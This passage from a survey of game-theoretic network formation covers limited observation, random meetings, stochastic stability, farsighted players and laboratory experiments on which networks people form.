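If a member could see the whole group, that member would know who was outside it and would link to one of them, since any new contact is worth more than a link costs. Every group in a disconnected equilibrium must therefore be too large for any member to see in full. McBride shows that each group needs at least 2x + 2 players, so the network needs at least eight players when x = 1 and twelve when x = 2. The link cost must also be close enough to the value of a contact that the risk of a redundant link deters players.

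### Assuming that others are rational

Player 2 believes that the players outside the group are isolated, but nobody would choose to stay isolated when a contact is worth 1 and a link costs 0.9. If player 2 realises this, player 2 will infer that each outsider has at least one partner. A new link is then worth at least 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so player 2 forms it.

McBride proves that if it is common knowledge that everyone is rational, this reasoning always leads to a connected network, however little of the network the players see.

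1. A player who thought that every other group was at least as large as their own would take the risk of linking to a stranger, because a successful link would bring in so many new contacts.
2. A player who does not link must therefore think that there may be a smaller group.
3. The members of that smaller group would have to think that there may be an even smaller one, or they would link to somebody themselves.
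4. Continuing in this way, somebody must eventually believe in a player who chooses to be isolated, and no rational player would.

This rules out separate groups but not circles. However, a player who hears the same news from two neighbours could detect a redundant link, and McBride shows that this kind of information rules out circles too.

The argument relies on everyone knowing that a contact is worth more than a link costs. If a single contact is worth less, a rational player can stay isolated, and the empty network is an equilibrium again.

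### Why stars are special

When x is at least 2 and a contact is worth more than a link costs, the only strict equilibrium is a centre-sponsored star that includes everyone. Bala and Goyal found the same network for players who see the whole network. The result does not require players to assume that others are rational.

In Bala and Goyal's game, other networks are not strict because some player can switch a link from a partner to that partner's partner without losing anything. Players can see this opportunity once x is 2, so every group must again be a centre-sponsored star.

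The centre of such a star can see every member of the group. If anybody were outside, the centre would know who they were and link to them, so two stars cannot coexist. The outer players are only two steps from one another, so they can also see everybody and know that further links would be redundant.

McBride points out that people can see roughly two steps in practice. The sociologist Noah Friedkin found that people usually know about their own contacts and their contacts' contacts, but little beyond that. The result is less secure if value falls with distance, because a player may then be unsure which change of partner would help, and other networks can also be strict.

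### Which kind of ignorance does more damage

In a later paper, McBride lets players differ in value and varies what they know about links and about values separately. With full information, the network is empty or minimally connected. If at least one player is worth more than a link costs, the possible departures from this are:

| What players know | Can redundant links last? | Can separate linked groups last? |
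|---|---|---|
| All links, but only their own value | No | Yes, unless players assume that others are rational |
| All values, but only their own links | Yes | Sometimes |
| Only their own links and value | Yes | Yes |

Players who see all the links can spot a redundant one, whatever the players are worth. But they may not link to another group because they believe its members are worth very little. This belief is hard to maintain if they think those members are rational, because someone in that group has formed a link and must consider it worth the cost. An outsider would get at least as much from linking to the same group. If players believe that others are rational, every equilibrium is again empty or minimally connected.

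The empty network remains possible even if everybody is worth more than a link costs. Without links to observe, players have no evidence about anyone's value, so each can keep believing that the others are not worth linking to.

Players who know all the values but see only their own links can make the opposite mistake of keeping redundant links. Whether they can also stay in separate groups depends on how much they can infer from their payoffs. Suppose five players are worth 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. A player who receives 1,010 from others must be reaching the players worth 10 and 1,000, and so knows who is missing. When every sum identifies its members like this, the network must be connected. Identical players have a harder time discovering a separate group because they learn only how many others they reach, so eight of them can settle in two lines.

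### When links need consent

In the connections model, where both players must agree to a link and pay for it, the same problems arise in smaller groups. *Limited Observation in Mutual Consent Networks* (McBride, 2006) adapts pairwise stability to limited information. A network is conjectural pairwise stable if no player expects to gain by cutting a link, no unlinked pair expects to gain by adding one, and nobody's beliefs contradict what they see.

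In the earlier example of two pairs with δ = 0.5 and c = 0.45, players 2 and 3 would each gain 0.30 by linking. If players can see only along their own links, player 2 can believe that players 3 and 4 are isolated and worth 80% of the usual amount. A link to player 3 would then bring 0.40 and cost 0.45, so player 2 refuses it. If the others have similar beliefs, the two pairs are stable.

Seeing further would not help, however large x is, because players see only along their own links. They never see the other component, which they need to know about. Cabau and Tenev's intermediaries judge their own importance from the part of the network around them, and they can stay in separate groups for a related reason.

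Suppose instead that player 2 can see the link between players 3 and 4 but does not know what either is worth. Player 4 pays 0.45 for the link, so a rational player 4 must be getting at least 0.45 from player 3, and player 2 would get the same. By the same reasoning, player 4 must be worth at least 0.45 as a direct partner, and so at least 0.225 at distance two. Player 2 can conclude that linking to player 3 would bring a net gain of at least 0.225, and player 3 can reason the same way about player 2.

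This is the replacement argument again, but player 2 infers the values from what the others do. McBride uses an example of two pairs to show that separate groups need not survive when players see all the links and know that the others are rational. So the single-component result does not strictly require players to know the values of players in other groups. It can be enough that they see the other group's links, know that its members face the same link costs, and trust them to keep only links worth having.

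Assuming that others are rational does not help players who cannot see the other group. In the one-sided game, everyone knew that a contact was worth more than a link, so no rational player could be isolated. Here, player 2 can believe that players 3 and 4 are worth too little to each other and so rationally stay isolated.

McBride proves that when players see only their own links and do not know what any individual partner is worth, a network is stable for some set of beliefs whenever no player would be better off alone. With four players, δ = 0.5 and c = 0.45, all 64 possible networks meet this condition, whereas only the 4 stars and 12 lines are stable with complete information.

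### When ignorance helps

Some of these additional networks are better than those informed players would form. At δ = 0.5 and c = 0.55, for example, four informed players would all be better off in a line than in the empty network, but the two in the middle would cut their links to the players at the ends.

Now suppose each player knows only his or her own links and total payoff. Player 2, in the middle of the line, has two links that together bring 1.25 and cost 1.10. Player 2 does not know that the link to player 1 brings only 0.50 of this. If player 2 believes that each link brings half, or 0.625, both seem worth keeping. If player 3 makes the same mistake, the line stays in place.

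If player 2 learned player 1's value and saw that player 1 had no other partner, player 2 would cut the link and gain 0.05. The line would then fall apart. McBride describes such links as individually harmful but socially beneficial.

Not knowing each other's values can also make it harder for players to leave a bad network. At the same link cost, five informed players could leave the empty network by agreeing to form a circle. But uninformed players may each believe that the others are worth so little that no network would be worth joining. The empty network can then survive even if groups of any size can rearrange their links together.

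McBride's results show which networks could last given suitable beliefs, not which are likely. The beliefs need only be consistent with what players see, and McBride acknowledges that this leaves a very large set of equilibria. The learning process in the first example is more restrictive because players start with common beliefs and revise them as they meet. Under that process, the two linked groups that limited sight allows could not last.

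Players might also learn more than their position in the network shows them, for instance by asking their contacts about others. But a contact may benefit from a link that the player would pay for, and McBride leaves open how players would decide which answers to believe.

*The formation of networks with local spillovers and limited observability* (2016) instead studies a growing network in which players' choices include random noise. When the noise is small, how far players can see into the network makes no difference, and strongly centralised networks emerge. When the noise is large, shorter sight makes the number of links vary more between players and raises the total payoff. The model closely reproduces many patterns in data on co-inventors and on scientific collaboration in physics and economics. Local search is important in all of these networks, although economists tend to search less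 locally for new collaborators.

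## Order of moves, mistakes and foresight

A pairwise stable network can last once it forms, but players may never reach it. When identical, informed players start without links and meet at random, they always end up in an empty or connected network, never in the only other stable kind, a linked group with outsiders. The outcome is less certain if players make mistakes, think about the future or cannot choose whom they meet.

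### Random meetings

Watts (2001), in *A Dynamic Model of Network Formation*, starts the connections model from the empty network. As in the learning model of the previous section, two players meet at random in each period and look only at the immediate change in their payoffs, but here they know what everyone is worth. The result depends on the link cost c:

- If c is below δ − δ², every pair links at its first meeting and keeps the link. The network is complete once every pair has met. For ten players, who form 45 pairs, this takes about 198 meetings on average.
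- If c is between δ − δ² and δ, two players who cannot yet reach each other always link when they meet, because each gains at least δ − c. For the same reason, nobody cuts a link that is their only route to somebody. Groups therefore merge and never split, and everyone ends up connected.
- If c is δ or more, the first two players to meet have nothing to gain from a link, and neither do the next two. The network stays empty forever.

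So for informed players who start without links, "empty or connected" holds at every link cost. With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.55, a circle of five with an isolated sixth player is still stable, but informed players can reach it only if they already have some links. Strangers could reach such a network in the previous section because they overestimated each other's value.

When c is below δ, players easily reach a connected network, but the efficient one is harder to reach. If c is between δ − δ² and δ, the efficient network is a star, which forms only if every newcomer meets the centre first. An isolated player links to the first person they meet. If that person is at the edge of the star, the newcomer ends up two steps from the centre. The centre would then gain only δ − δ² from a direct link, which is less than c, so it refuses.

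We can calculate how often the meetings happen in the right order. Once the first two players have linked, either can become the centre, and the next link extends their pair with probability 4/(n + 1). After that, when the star has m members, the next newcomer joins at the centre with probability 2/(n + m − 1). Multiplying these probabilities gives:

| Number of players | Chance that a star forms |
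|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 27% |
| 5 | 4.8% |
| 6 | 0.63% |
| 10 | About 1 in 3.4 million |

The figure for four players matches the one in *Evolution of Networks*. Watts proves that the chance goes to zero as the number of players grows.

Failing to form a star sometimes lowers the total payoff only slightly. With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.30, four players who don't form a star form a circle, and their payoffs sum to 2.6 instead of 2.7.

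### Counting mistakes

Jackson and Watts (2002), in *The Evolution of Social and Economic Networks*, define an improving path as a series of networks, each differing from the one before by a single link. Two players add a link only if at least one of them gains and neither loses, and they cut a link only if at least one of them gains. A network is pairwise stable if no improving path leaves it. Some improving paths cycle and never reach a pairwise stable network.

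Jackson and Watts then add a small probability ε that players do the opposite of what they want, for example by cutting a valuable link. Any network can now eventually change into any other, so none lasts forever. A network is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time that players spend in it does not shrink to zero as ε approaches zero.

What matters is how many mistakes it takes to leave each network. If ε is 1%, a change that needs three mistakes is far rarer than a change that needs one. Take five players with δ = 0.5 and c = 0.55, for whom only the empty network and the circle of five are stable. The quickest way from the empty network to the circle is:

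| Players who link | Effect on their payoffs | Mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −0.05 each | Yes |
| 3 and 4 | −0.05 each | Yes |
| 4 and 5 | −0.05 for player 4, +0.20 for player 5 | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | +0.325 for player 2, +0.20 for player 3 | No |
| 1 and 5 | +0.0125 each | No |

Two mistakes are not enough. Linking to an isolated player gives the partner a benefit of 0.50 but costs 0.55, so players do it only by mistake, and each mistake can connect at most two isolated players.

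A single mistake can take the players from the circle back to a network with no links. If a link in the circle breaks, the five players form a line, and only three pairs would change anything if they met. If the two end players meet, they restore the circle. If either end player meets its neighbour, the neighbour cuts their link and gains 0.05. So the line loses an end player two times out of three, and then keeps shrinking until no links are left, unless somebody makes another mistake.

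The empty network is therefore the only stochastically stable one. As mistakes become rarer, the share of time the players spend in the circle shrinks roughly in proportion to ε². The payoffs sum to 2.0 in the circle and 0 in the empty network, so when mistakes are rare, the players spend most of their time in the network with the lower total payoff. Jackson and Watts show that this can happen even when an efficient network is pairwise stable.

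When c is below δ, the empty network is no longer stable, and mistakes mainly affect the shape of the network. *Evolution of Networks* analyzes the case of four players with c between δ − δ² and δ − δ³, where the star and the circle are both stable. A single mistake can turn either into the other, so both are stochastically stable, but when mistakes are very rare, the players spend about 88% of their time in the circle.

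The star is more fragile than the circle. A mistake in the star leads to a circle two times out of three, while a mistake in the circle leads to a star only about 9% of the time. If a link in the circle breaks, the two players at the ends of the resulting line link again. A star can emerge only if two opposite players link by mistake and the next few meetings happen in the right order.

Separate groups are very rare in this example. With mistakes in 1% of meetings, the four players spend about 99.8% of their time in connected networks and about 0.01% in two separate pairs.

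### A shortcut for finding stochastically stable networks

Counting mistakes is easy with two stable networks but quickly becomes impractical with many. Tercieux and Vannetelbosch (2004), in *A Characterization of Stochastically Stable Networks*, note that the time required by every known method grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They propose a simpler test. A network is the only stochastically stable one if, after any change to up to half of all possible links, players who follow improving paths always return to it.

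In one example, four players each earn 10 in the empty network. In any other network, a player with at least one link earns the total number of links in the network, and an isolated player earns nothing. The empty network and the complete network, where everyone earns 6, are both pairwise stable.

If one link forms by mistake, its two players cut it if they are the next to meet, because that raises their payoffs from 1 to 10. But if any of the other five pairs meets first, that pair adds a second link, which raises both players' payoffs to 2. From then on, players gain by adding links and lose by cutting them, so they go on to form the complete network. A single mistake can therefore move the players from the empty network to the complete one. Going back takes five mistakes, because the players rebuild the complete network whenever at least two of its six links are left. The complete network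 passes the test, although every player would be better off with no links.

The test is not always conclusive. In the example with five players, the circle has five of the ten possible links, so it differs from the empty network by exactly half of all possible links. Players who start at the circle stay there, so the empty network fails the test, even though counting mistakes shows that it is the only stochastically stable network.

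Tercieux and Vannetelbosch therefore extend the test to sets of networks. There is always exactly one smallest set that passes, and it includes every stochastically stable network. It may contain no pairwise stable network, which they consider a weakness of pairwise stability. Players may leave a network after a mistake and rarely return to it, even if the network is safe against any single change.

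### Newcomers who choose imperfectly

In Watts's process, a star is unlikely because newcomers link to whomever they happen to meet. *The formation of networks with local spillovers and limited observability* lets newcomers choose their partners. Players arrive one at a time, and each newcomer sees a random sample of the existing players and those players' partners, then forms a fixed number of links with the people who seem most valuable. Value falls so quickly with distance that a potential partner's appeal depends on how many links that person has, plus a random term for personal fit or errors of judgement.

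When the random term is small, newcomers choose the best-connected people they can see, who then become even better connected. This produces the strongly centralised networks mentioned in the previous section. Even a small sample probably reveals the best-connected players, because they are partners of so many others.

When the random term is large, a newcomer who sees everybody chooses almost at random, but one who sees only a few people and their partners is still more likely to come across somebody with many links. Limited sight therefore distributes links more unequally among players. It also raises the total payoff, but this result assumes that, for a given number of links, the total is highest when a few players hold as many of them as possible.

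The model explains the shape of a network better than it explains why nobody is isolated, because it assumes that a link never harms anyone and that every newcomer forms at least one.

### When players choose only how much to socialise

In *Strategic Random Networks*, Golub and Livne (2010) study players who cannot choose particular partners. Their main example is a group of new business students who decide how many parties to attend. The more two students socialise, the more likely they are to become friends.

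Each player gains v₁ from every friend and a smaller amount v₂ from every friend of a friend. If a player's effort produces F friends in expectation, it lowers their payoff by (c/2) · F², where c now measures how quickly socialising becomes tiring. All players are identical and choose their effort before they know which friendships will form.

In a large group, one more friend brings v₁ directly and about v₂ · F through that friend's own friends. The cost of an additional friend is c · F. If v₂ is less than c, the two are equal when

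F = v₁/(c − v₂)

This number does not depend on the size of the group. But if v₂ is greater than c, the benefit of another friend grows faster than the cost, so players socialise more until their friends mostly know the same people. That happens when F is roughly √(n · ln(v₂/c)), which grows with the number of players, n.

With v₁ = 1 and c = 0.5, the equilibrium changes abruptly as v₂ passes 0.5:

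| Value of a friend's friend | Friends each, 1 million players | Friends each, 100 million players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.6 | About 430 | About 4,300 |

A large network is almost certainly connected above the threshold, with no two players more than about three steps apart, and almost certainly disconnected below it. Golub and Livne call disconnected networks fragmented, although some are nearly connected. If players average ten friends each, only about 45 in a million have none, and nearly all the others belong to one large group. The network breaks into many small groups only if players average fewer than one friend each, as they do when v₁ = 0.3, v₂ = 0.1 and c = 0.5.

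These small groups are consistent with the single-component result. Two people from different groups might both want to be friends, but they chose their effort before the groups existed and could not direct it at each other. The replacement argument applies only if an outsider can propose a link to a particular insider.

Players also socialise too little, because they ignore what their friendships are worth to their existing friends. For the group as a whole, the threshold is v₂ = c/2 instead of c. When v₂ is between c/2 and c, like the 0.4 in the table, players have about ten friends each, though all would be much better off with hundreds or thousands. Golub and Livne suggest that sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn may have pushed some groups over the threshold by making friends of friends more useful.

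All these results concern equilibria in which everyone makes the same positive effort. There is also always an equilibrium in which nobody socialises, because one person's effort achieves nothing if nobody else makes any. The same coordination failure sustains the empty network in Myerson's consent game.

### What patient players can sustain

So far, players have judged each change by its immediate effect or made a single choice. In *Dynamic Network Formation with Foresighted Agents*, by Song and van der Schaar, players meet repeatedly and care about future payoffs. In each period, a randomly chosen pair can form a link, and every player can cut any of their own links. Players then receive that period's payoffs. A discount factor between 0 and 1 measures their patience. At 0.97, a payoff in the next period is worth 97% of the same payoff now.

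Song and van der Schaar prove that players can reach and keep any network that satisfies three conditions:

1. Every player's payoff in the network is greater than 0.
2. The players are patient enough.
3. A public signal tells everyone whether somebody has recently departed from the plan.

The players agree on a target network and form or keep only the links that belong to it. If anyone visibly departs from the plan, everybody cuts all their links for a fixed number of periods and then starts again. A player who departs gains for at most one period and then earns nothing for many periods. Nobody can avoid the punishment alone, because both players must agree to form a link.

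This theorem allows many networks. If c is below δ, every player with at least one link earns more than 0, so patient players can sustain any network in which nobody is isolated. With four players, δ = 0.5 and c = 0.45, they can sustain 41 of the 64 possible networks, while only 16 are pairwise stable.

Three of the 41 networks consist of two separate pairs. Each player earns 0.05, so the first condition holds. Patient, identical, fully informed players can therefore remain in two separate groups, even though each would earn at least 0.35 in a line.

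This requires little foresight, however. The theorem's only test of stability is whether a player can gain by acting alone, and the two pairs already passed it because they were a Nash equilibrium of the consent game.

The pairs are much harder to keep apart if players 2 and 3 can change their plans together. Each would gain 0.30 in the first period. For very patient players, a punishment that took away 0.05 in each of more than six later periods would outweigh that gain. But two players who meet during the punishment have a reason not to carry it out, because they can link and earn 0.05 each instead of nothing.

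Song and van der Schaar consider groups that act together, but their result applies only to networks in which no group could do better by itself. A network of two separate pairs doesn't qualify, since players 1, 2 and 3 could form a line and earn 0.30, 0.10 and 0.30. Patience therefore weakens the single-component result only where players cannot make agreements in pairs, and the replacement argument relies on such agreements.

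### When patience helps

Foresight makes a bigger difference when c is above δ, because players may accept a loss now for a gain later. With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.55, players who consider only their current payoff never leave the empty network. Patient players can build a circle of five, in which each earns 0.40 per period. If they form only the links of the circle, they complete it after about 23 meetings on average. Until then, no player loses more than 0.10 per period, so even a player who loses that much every period can expect to recover the loss within six periods of completing the circle.

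Patience can also keep together networks that would otherwise break up, such as the line of four at the same link cost. The two middle players would gain 0.05 by cutting off the ends, but they have a reason not to if they expect everyone else to cut their links in response.

Mistakes also do less damage. Song and van der Schaar show that if mistakes are rare enough, patient players who follow these strategies are in the target network most of the time. After a link in the circle breaks, they rebuild it, whereas players who look only at the present usually end up with no links.

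Even patient players cannot sustain a network in which one of them earns less than 0, because that player would do better by cutting all their links for good. This rules out the star when c is above δ, even where it is efficient, because the centre gets a negative payoff from every link. When c is below δ, the centre's payoff is positive, and patient players can form the star however many of them there are.

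The theorem does not cover a circle with an outsider, because the outsider earns exactly 0. Patient players can probably sustain that network too, because the outsider cannot disturb it alone and the members can plan to refuse any link with the outsider.

### When patience does not help

Dutta, Ghosal and Ray (2005), in *Farsighted network formation*, reach a less optimistic conclusion. In their three-player example, with one link, the two linked players earn 1 each and the third earns nothing. With two links, nobody earns anything. With all three links, each player earns 1. The complete network is the only efficient one, with a total payoff of 3, compared with 2 for a single link.

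To get from one link to the complete network, the players must pass through a network with two links. The original pair would earn nothing in the meantime and be no better off at the end. Dutta and colleagues prove that if players are patient enough, no equilibrium without randomised choices leads to the complete network from every starting point. Three identical, informed and patient players who start without links form one link and stop, which leaves one player out and makes the network neither empty nor connected.

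Song and van der Schaar use the same example to show that patient players can reach the complete network after all, if the discount factor is above 0.97 and punishments last at least 60 periods. They print the payoff in a single pair as twice the correct value, which would make the pair more efficient than the complete network.

They attribute the difference to what players know about the past. In Dutta and colleagues' model, players respond only to the current network and to who is meeting. If a member of the pair refuses to link to the third player, the network stays the same, so nobody can punish the refusal unless there is a public signal.

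The models also differ in who can change plans. Dutta and colleagues let two players who meet agree on a different action, while Song and van der Schaar's main theorem considers only changes by individuals. If pairs could agree to link during a punishment, the two players would earn 1 each instead of nothing, and the threat of punishment would be much weaker. The optimistic result therefore depends on excluding such agreements as well as on good information.

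Patience also creates a problem when the first links lose money. Each player would rather let the others form those links and join once the network is profitable. Dutta and colleagues point out that if everyone waits, the network never starts. They prove that some equilibrium still leads to the complete network if members of a group share its value equally and, once a group has stopped losing money, every extra link raises both the group's total value and the payoffs of the two players who form it.

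The circle of five at c = 0.55 does not meet that last condition, because another link would lower the payoff of each player who added it from 0.40 to 0.10. Something else must deter a player there from waiting for the others, such as the punishments in Song and van der Schaar's model.

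## What people do in laboratory experiments

Economists have also had people play link-formation games for money, with earnings based on the game's payoffs. Most of these experiments test both whether the network is empty or connected, as predicted, and whether it has a particular predicted shape, such as a star or a wheel. A group can connect everyone without forming the predicted shape.

### Six players in search of a star

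*In search of stars* (Goeree, Riedl and Ule, 2005) reports an experiment in which groups of six people played 30 rounds of Bala and Goyal's two-way game with decay. In each round, all six chose their links at the same time and then saw the whole network. Each link cost the player who formed it 24 points. Players earned 16 points for each person one link away, 12 for each person two links away, 9 at three links, 7 at four and 5 at five.

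With these numbers, the only Nash networks for identical players are the empty network and stars in which the outer players pay for the links. The centre of such a star earns 5 × 16 = 80, and each outer player earns 16 + 48 − 24 = 40. In the empty network, nobody gains by forming a link, because it costs 24 and an isolated player is worth only 16.

Seven groups of identical players formed 210 networks, none of which was empty or a Nash network. Only 2 of the 35 networks in the last five rounds were stars, and in both the centre could have done better by dropping a link it was paying for. Another nine were one link away from a star. About three of the six players in a group were still changing their links from one round to the next.

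Other groups included one player whose links cost only 7, one player who was worth twice as much to the others, or one of each. In some of these groups everybody knew who the special players were, and in others only the special players themselves knew. In the last five rounds, the number of stars was:

| Group | Special players known | Special players not known |
|---|---|---|
| Six identical players | 2 of 35 | – |
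| One low-cost player | 5 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| One high-value player | 15 of 20 | 25 of 30 |
| One of each | 19 of 20 | 18 of 30 |

Groups formed stars more often when they included a high-value player, but including a low-cost player helped little. When a group had one of each and its members knew which players these were, every star that formed had the high-value player at its centre, although the total payoff would have been higher if the low-cost player had paid for all the links.

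The high-value player gives everyone an obvious person to link to. The first link is also worth paying for, since it brings 32 and costs 24, so the empty network is no longer an equilibrium. The payoff gap narrows too, because an outer player now earns 56 while the centre still earns 80. The experiment cannot separate these effects, but results from the low-cost groups suggest that a narrow gap is not enough. If a low-cost centre pays for every link, it earns 45 and the others earn 64, which is a smaller gap, yet such stars were rare.

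Goeree and colleagues suggest that a central player with low linking costs is tempted to drop links and let the outer players pay for them instead. The central player loses only 9 points by dropping one link, while the player it cuts off loses 64 and can recover 40 by paying for a new link.

### Wheels form, and stars do not

Falk and Kosfeld (2003), in *It's all about connections*, compared one-way and two-way flow without decay. Their 160 participants played in groups of four for five periods, then joined new groups for another five, and then did so once more. Each player reached was worth 10 points. Every combination of flow and link cost produced 120 networks:

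| Flow and link cost | Strict Nash networks | Share that matched | Connected (at least) | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way, 5 | Wheel | 41% | 48% | 0% |
| One-way, 15 | Wheel and empty | 52% | 52% | 0% |
| One-way, 25 | Wheel and empty | 59% | 49% | 10% |
| Two-way, 5 | Centre-sponsored star | 0% | 31% | 0% |
| Two-way, 15 | Empty | 0% | 33% | 0% |

The connected shares are minimums because they leave out most networks with redundant links. With one-way flow at the two higher costs, the true shares can be only slightly higher, because hardly anybody paid for more than one link, and four players with one link each are connected only if the links form a wheel. With two-way flow, the true shares could be much higher, because many groups had four links when three were enough to connect everyone.

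The two-way predictions failed completely on the shape of the networks but did better on whether they were empty or connected, though at least some groups left people out. When a link cost 15, a third of the networks connected everybody without a redundant link, but only 9% of all networks were Nash networks. So in about a quarter of the networks, everyone was connected only because somebody paid 15 for a link that brought in one person worth 10.

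The one-way groups also improved with practice. Averaged over the three link costs, the share of Nash networks rose from 13% in the first period to 83% in the last. When links cost 25, every group was in equilibrium in the last two periods. With two-way flow, groups improved within each set of five periods when links cost 5, but hardly improved when links cost 15.

*Dynamic Network Formation with Foresighted Agents* cites both of these experiments, and the one in Rong and Houser's *Growing Stars* (2015), as evidence that stars and other typical equilibrium networks emerge in only a small fraction of cases. This summary is fair for stars but not for the wheel, and it does not indicate how many of the other networks were connected.

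### Why stars are hard to form

One explanation is that a star is harder to coordinate on than a wheel. Everyone does the same thing in a wheel, but one player in a star must act differently from the rest, and when players are identical, nothing indicates who that should be. The success of groups with a high-value player fits this explanation.

Falk and Kosfeld doubt that difficulty coordinating is the full explanation, because a group that has reached an equilibrium has already coordinated. One-way groups that were in a Nash network in one period were in one again in the next 82% to 100% of the time. For two-way groups, this happened 42% of the time when links cost 5 and 11% of the time when they cost 15, although the 11% is based on only nine cases.

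They put more weight on a dislike of unequal payoffs. All four players earn the same in a wheel, but in a centre-sponsored star with a link cost of 5, the centre earns 25 and the others 40. Participants were less likely to keep their links after a period with unequal payoffs, even after controlling for whether those links had been a best response, and the effect was stronger with two-way flow. Goeree and colleagues also found that ordinary players changed their links more often when others had earned more, except in groups whose only special player was a high-value one.

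Two-way groups might also leave an equilibrium for a simpler reason. None of the equilibria they reached was strict, and a player who switches between equally good partners can undo the network, as in Bala and Goyal's learning process. Participants who disliked inequality could therefore produce similar figures to those who were merely indifferent between partners.

A dislike of inequality also doesn't explain why nobody chose the empty network in the two-way game when a link cost 15, since all four players would have earned the same in that network. Falk and Kosfeld suggest that people also care about the total payoff, which is very low when nobody has a link.

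Lack of time is a weaker explanation for why players fail to settle. Fifteen periods with changing partners may be too few, but Goeree's identical players did not settle even after 30 rounds with the same partners. Whether people choose simultaneously or in turn may matter more than how long they have. If everyone chooses at once, two players can pay for the same link, or both can drop their links because each expects the other to keep theirs.

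### Ten players, fifty players and continuous time

In *Experimental Evidence on Group Size Effects in Network Formation Games* (2024), Choi, Goyal and colleagues let people add and drop links at any time during a six-minute game, with the first minute for practice. The groups had 10 or 50 members, far more than in the earlier experiments. Some games had one-way flow without decay, and others had two-way flow with decay.

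| Game | Groups of 10 | Groups of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One-way | Connected, close to a wheel, over 90% of the highest possible total payoff | Not connected, less than 50% |
| Two-way | Connected, close to a star, nearly 90% | Connected, over 80% |

With two-way flow, people formed something close to a star even though payoffs were very unequal, which counts against the idea that people will not tolerate a star's inequality. Choi and colleagues think that continuous time helped their one-way groups of 10 get closer to equilibrium than smaller groups had in earlier experiments, and it may have helped the two-way groups too. But the designs also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing.

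The prediction that networks end up empty or connected failed most clearly in the one-way groups of 50. A contact was worth 10 points and a link cost 100, so a link was worthwhile only if it gave access to more than ten people. People formed neither a wheel nor an empty network, whereas in computer simulations where players always chose the best immediate change, 96% of runs with 50 players ended in a wheel and the rest in the empty network.

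Part of the trouble in the large one-way groups was that participants tended to link to the person with the most links. This rule makes sense in a two-way star, where the best-connected person is the quickest route to everyone else. But with one-way flow and no decay, the value of a link depends on how many people the partner can reach, and someone with a single link may reach the whole group.

A wheel is also fragile. If one player drops a link, the others reach only the people ahead of them in the broken ring. Under the experiment's payoffs, the group's total payoff then falls by more than half, whether the group has 10 members or 50, and a group of 50 has five times as many links that could be dropped as a group of 10. In a two-way star, losing one link cuts off only one person.

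### When both players must agree

Carrillo and Gaduh (2012), in *The Strategic Formation of Networks*, studied links that need both players' consent. Six identical players started without links. Each turn, a computer sorted them into three pairs, and the members of each pair could propose a link to each other or remove an existing one. A match lasted at least 12 turns unless all six players were satisfied sooner. After those 12 turns, each turn had a 20% chance of being the last. Payment depended only on the final network.

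A player's benefit depended on the size of their group, and each link cost 15 points at both ends. By varying the benefits, Carrillo and Gaduh created four games with different pairwise stable networks, and ran 32 matches of each:

| Benefit in a group of 2, 3, 5 and 6 | Pairwise stable networks | Matches that ended there | Matches that ended connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 42, 43 | None | – | 3 |
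| 10, 17, 38, 44 | Empty, or five linked players and an outsider | 0 empty, 17 with an outsider | 5 |
| 29, 36, 43, 44 | Three pairs | 15 | 0 |
| 19, 36, 44, 45 | Two groups of three | 10 | 2 |

The last column leaves out networks with redundant links, but only five of the 128 matches ended in one.

In the third game, joining two pairs would raise each member's benefit by less than 14, but the two players who formed the link would each pay 15. The single-component result does not apply, because a link benefits a player who already has a partner much less than one who has none. Connecting all six players would have raised the total payoff from 84 to 114, but none of the 32 groups did so, even though the players were identical and had full information.

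The second game has a stable network that is neither empty nor connected. A member of a linked group of five who formed a link with the sixth player would gain 6 in benefits and pay 15, so the member refuses, although the outsider would gain 29. More than half of the matches ended with five players linked and one left out.

The same game also tests whether coordination failure leaves players stuck at the empty network. Two players who form the first link each lose 5, yet none of the 32 matches ended empty. In the first six turns of this game, only 56% of choices gave the best immediate payoff, compared with 76% to 83% in the other games. This suggests that participants deliberately accepted losses to get a larger group started.

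Participants lost little by such moves, however, because intermediate payoffs did not count, whereas they do in the dynamic models. Goeree's and Falk and Kosfeld's participants did earn points in every round, and they also avoided the empty network almost entirely, so people seem less drawn to it than the players in the theoretical models.

People were slow to cut links. In the first 12 turns, they removed a link less than 40% of the time when doing so would have immediately raised their payoff, but they proposed a profitable link 88% of the time. Carrillo and Gaduh point out that a player can remove a link later without anyone's consent, so they lose little by waiting. As the end approached, participants cut more of these links.

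### Short-sighted and farsighted players

Dekel (2023), in *Essays on Network Formation and Farsighted Behavior*, designed a game in which short-sighted players should split into two groups. A randomly chosen member of a group of four could add or delete one of his or her own links, without needing consent, and the round normally ended when all four agreed to stop. Again, only final networks counted for payment. The main payoffs were:

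| Network | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Empty | 10 each |
| Two separate pairs | 20 each |
| Circle | 30 each |
| Complete except for one link | 50 for the two unlinked players, 25 for the others |
| Complete | 40 each |

When players are in two separate pairs, anyone who adds a link between the pairs sees their payoff fall from 20 to 5 or less, so short-sighted players stop there. Farsighted players consider where a series of moves will end. The theory predicts that they form the circle if they assume nobody else will move when they do not, and the complete network or one missing a single link if they expect others to move anyway.

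The 120 participants played 120 rounds, and 114 ended by agreement. Two ended in separate pairs, 10 in the circle and 101 in one of the last two networks. The complete network alone accounted for 87%. The pattern was the same in each group's first round, so participants did not have to learn it from earlier rounds.

Dekel doubts that participants chose the complete network because it treats everyone alike. Participants in positions worth 50 points voted to stop there 74% of the time, even though they could have expected the round to continue to 40 points each, because the others had only 25 points and could refuse to stop.

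Participants also took a separate test of how well they could think several steps ahead in a counting game. Those with higher scores made fewer of the moves that a short-sighted player would make.

Dekel based this game on an experiment by Kirchsteiger and colleagues in which links needed consent, but dropped that requirement to simplify the game. When players were in two separate pairs, one player who saw how to get out of that arrangement could therefore take the first step alone. If links had needed consent, two players from different pairs would both have had to accept a temporary loss.

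### What small groups with given payoffs can test

In these experiments, the experimenters set the payoffs, and participants knew what a link cost and what it could earn them. They could usually see the whole network on a screen. The results therefore show how people behave when the assumptions about payoffs and information hold, or when an experimenter changes one of them, but not whether real friendships or research partnerships have such payoffs.

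A group that is still rearranging its links in the last round, as Goeree's identical players were, has failed to find any stable network. This is a problem for the theory as a forecast, but it does not contradict the replacement argument, because the group has not found a stable network that the theory rules out.

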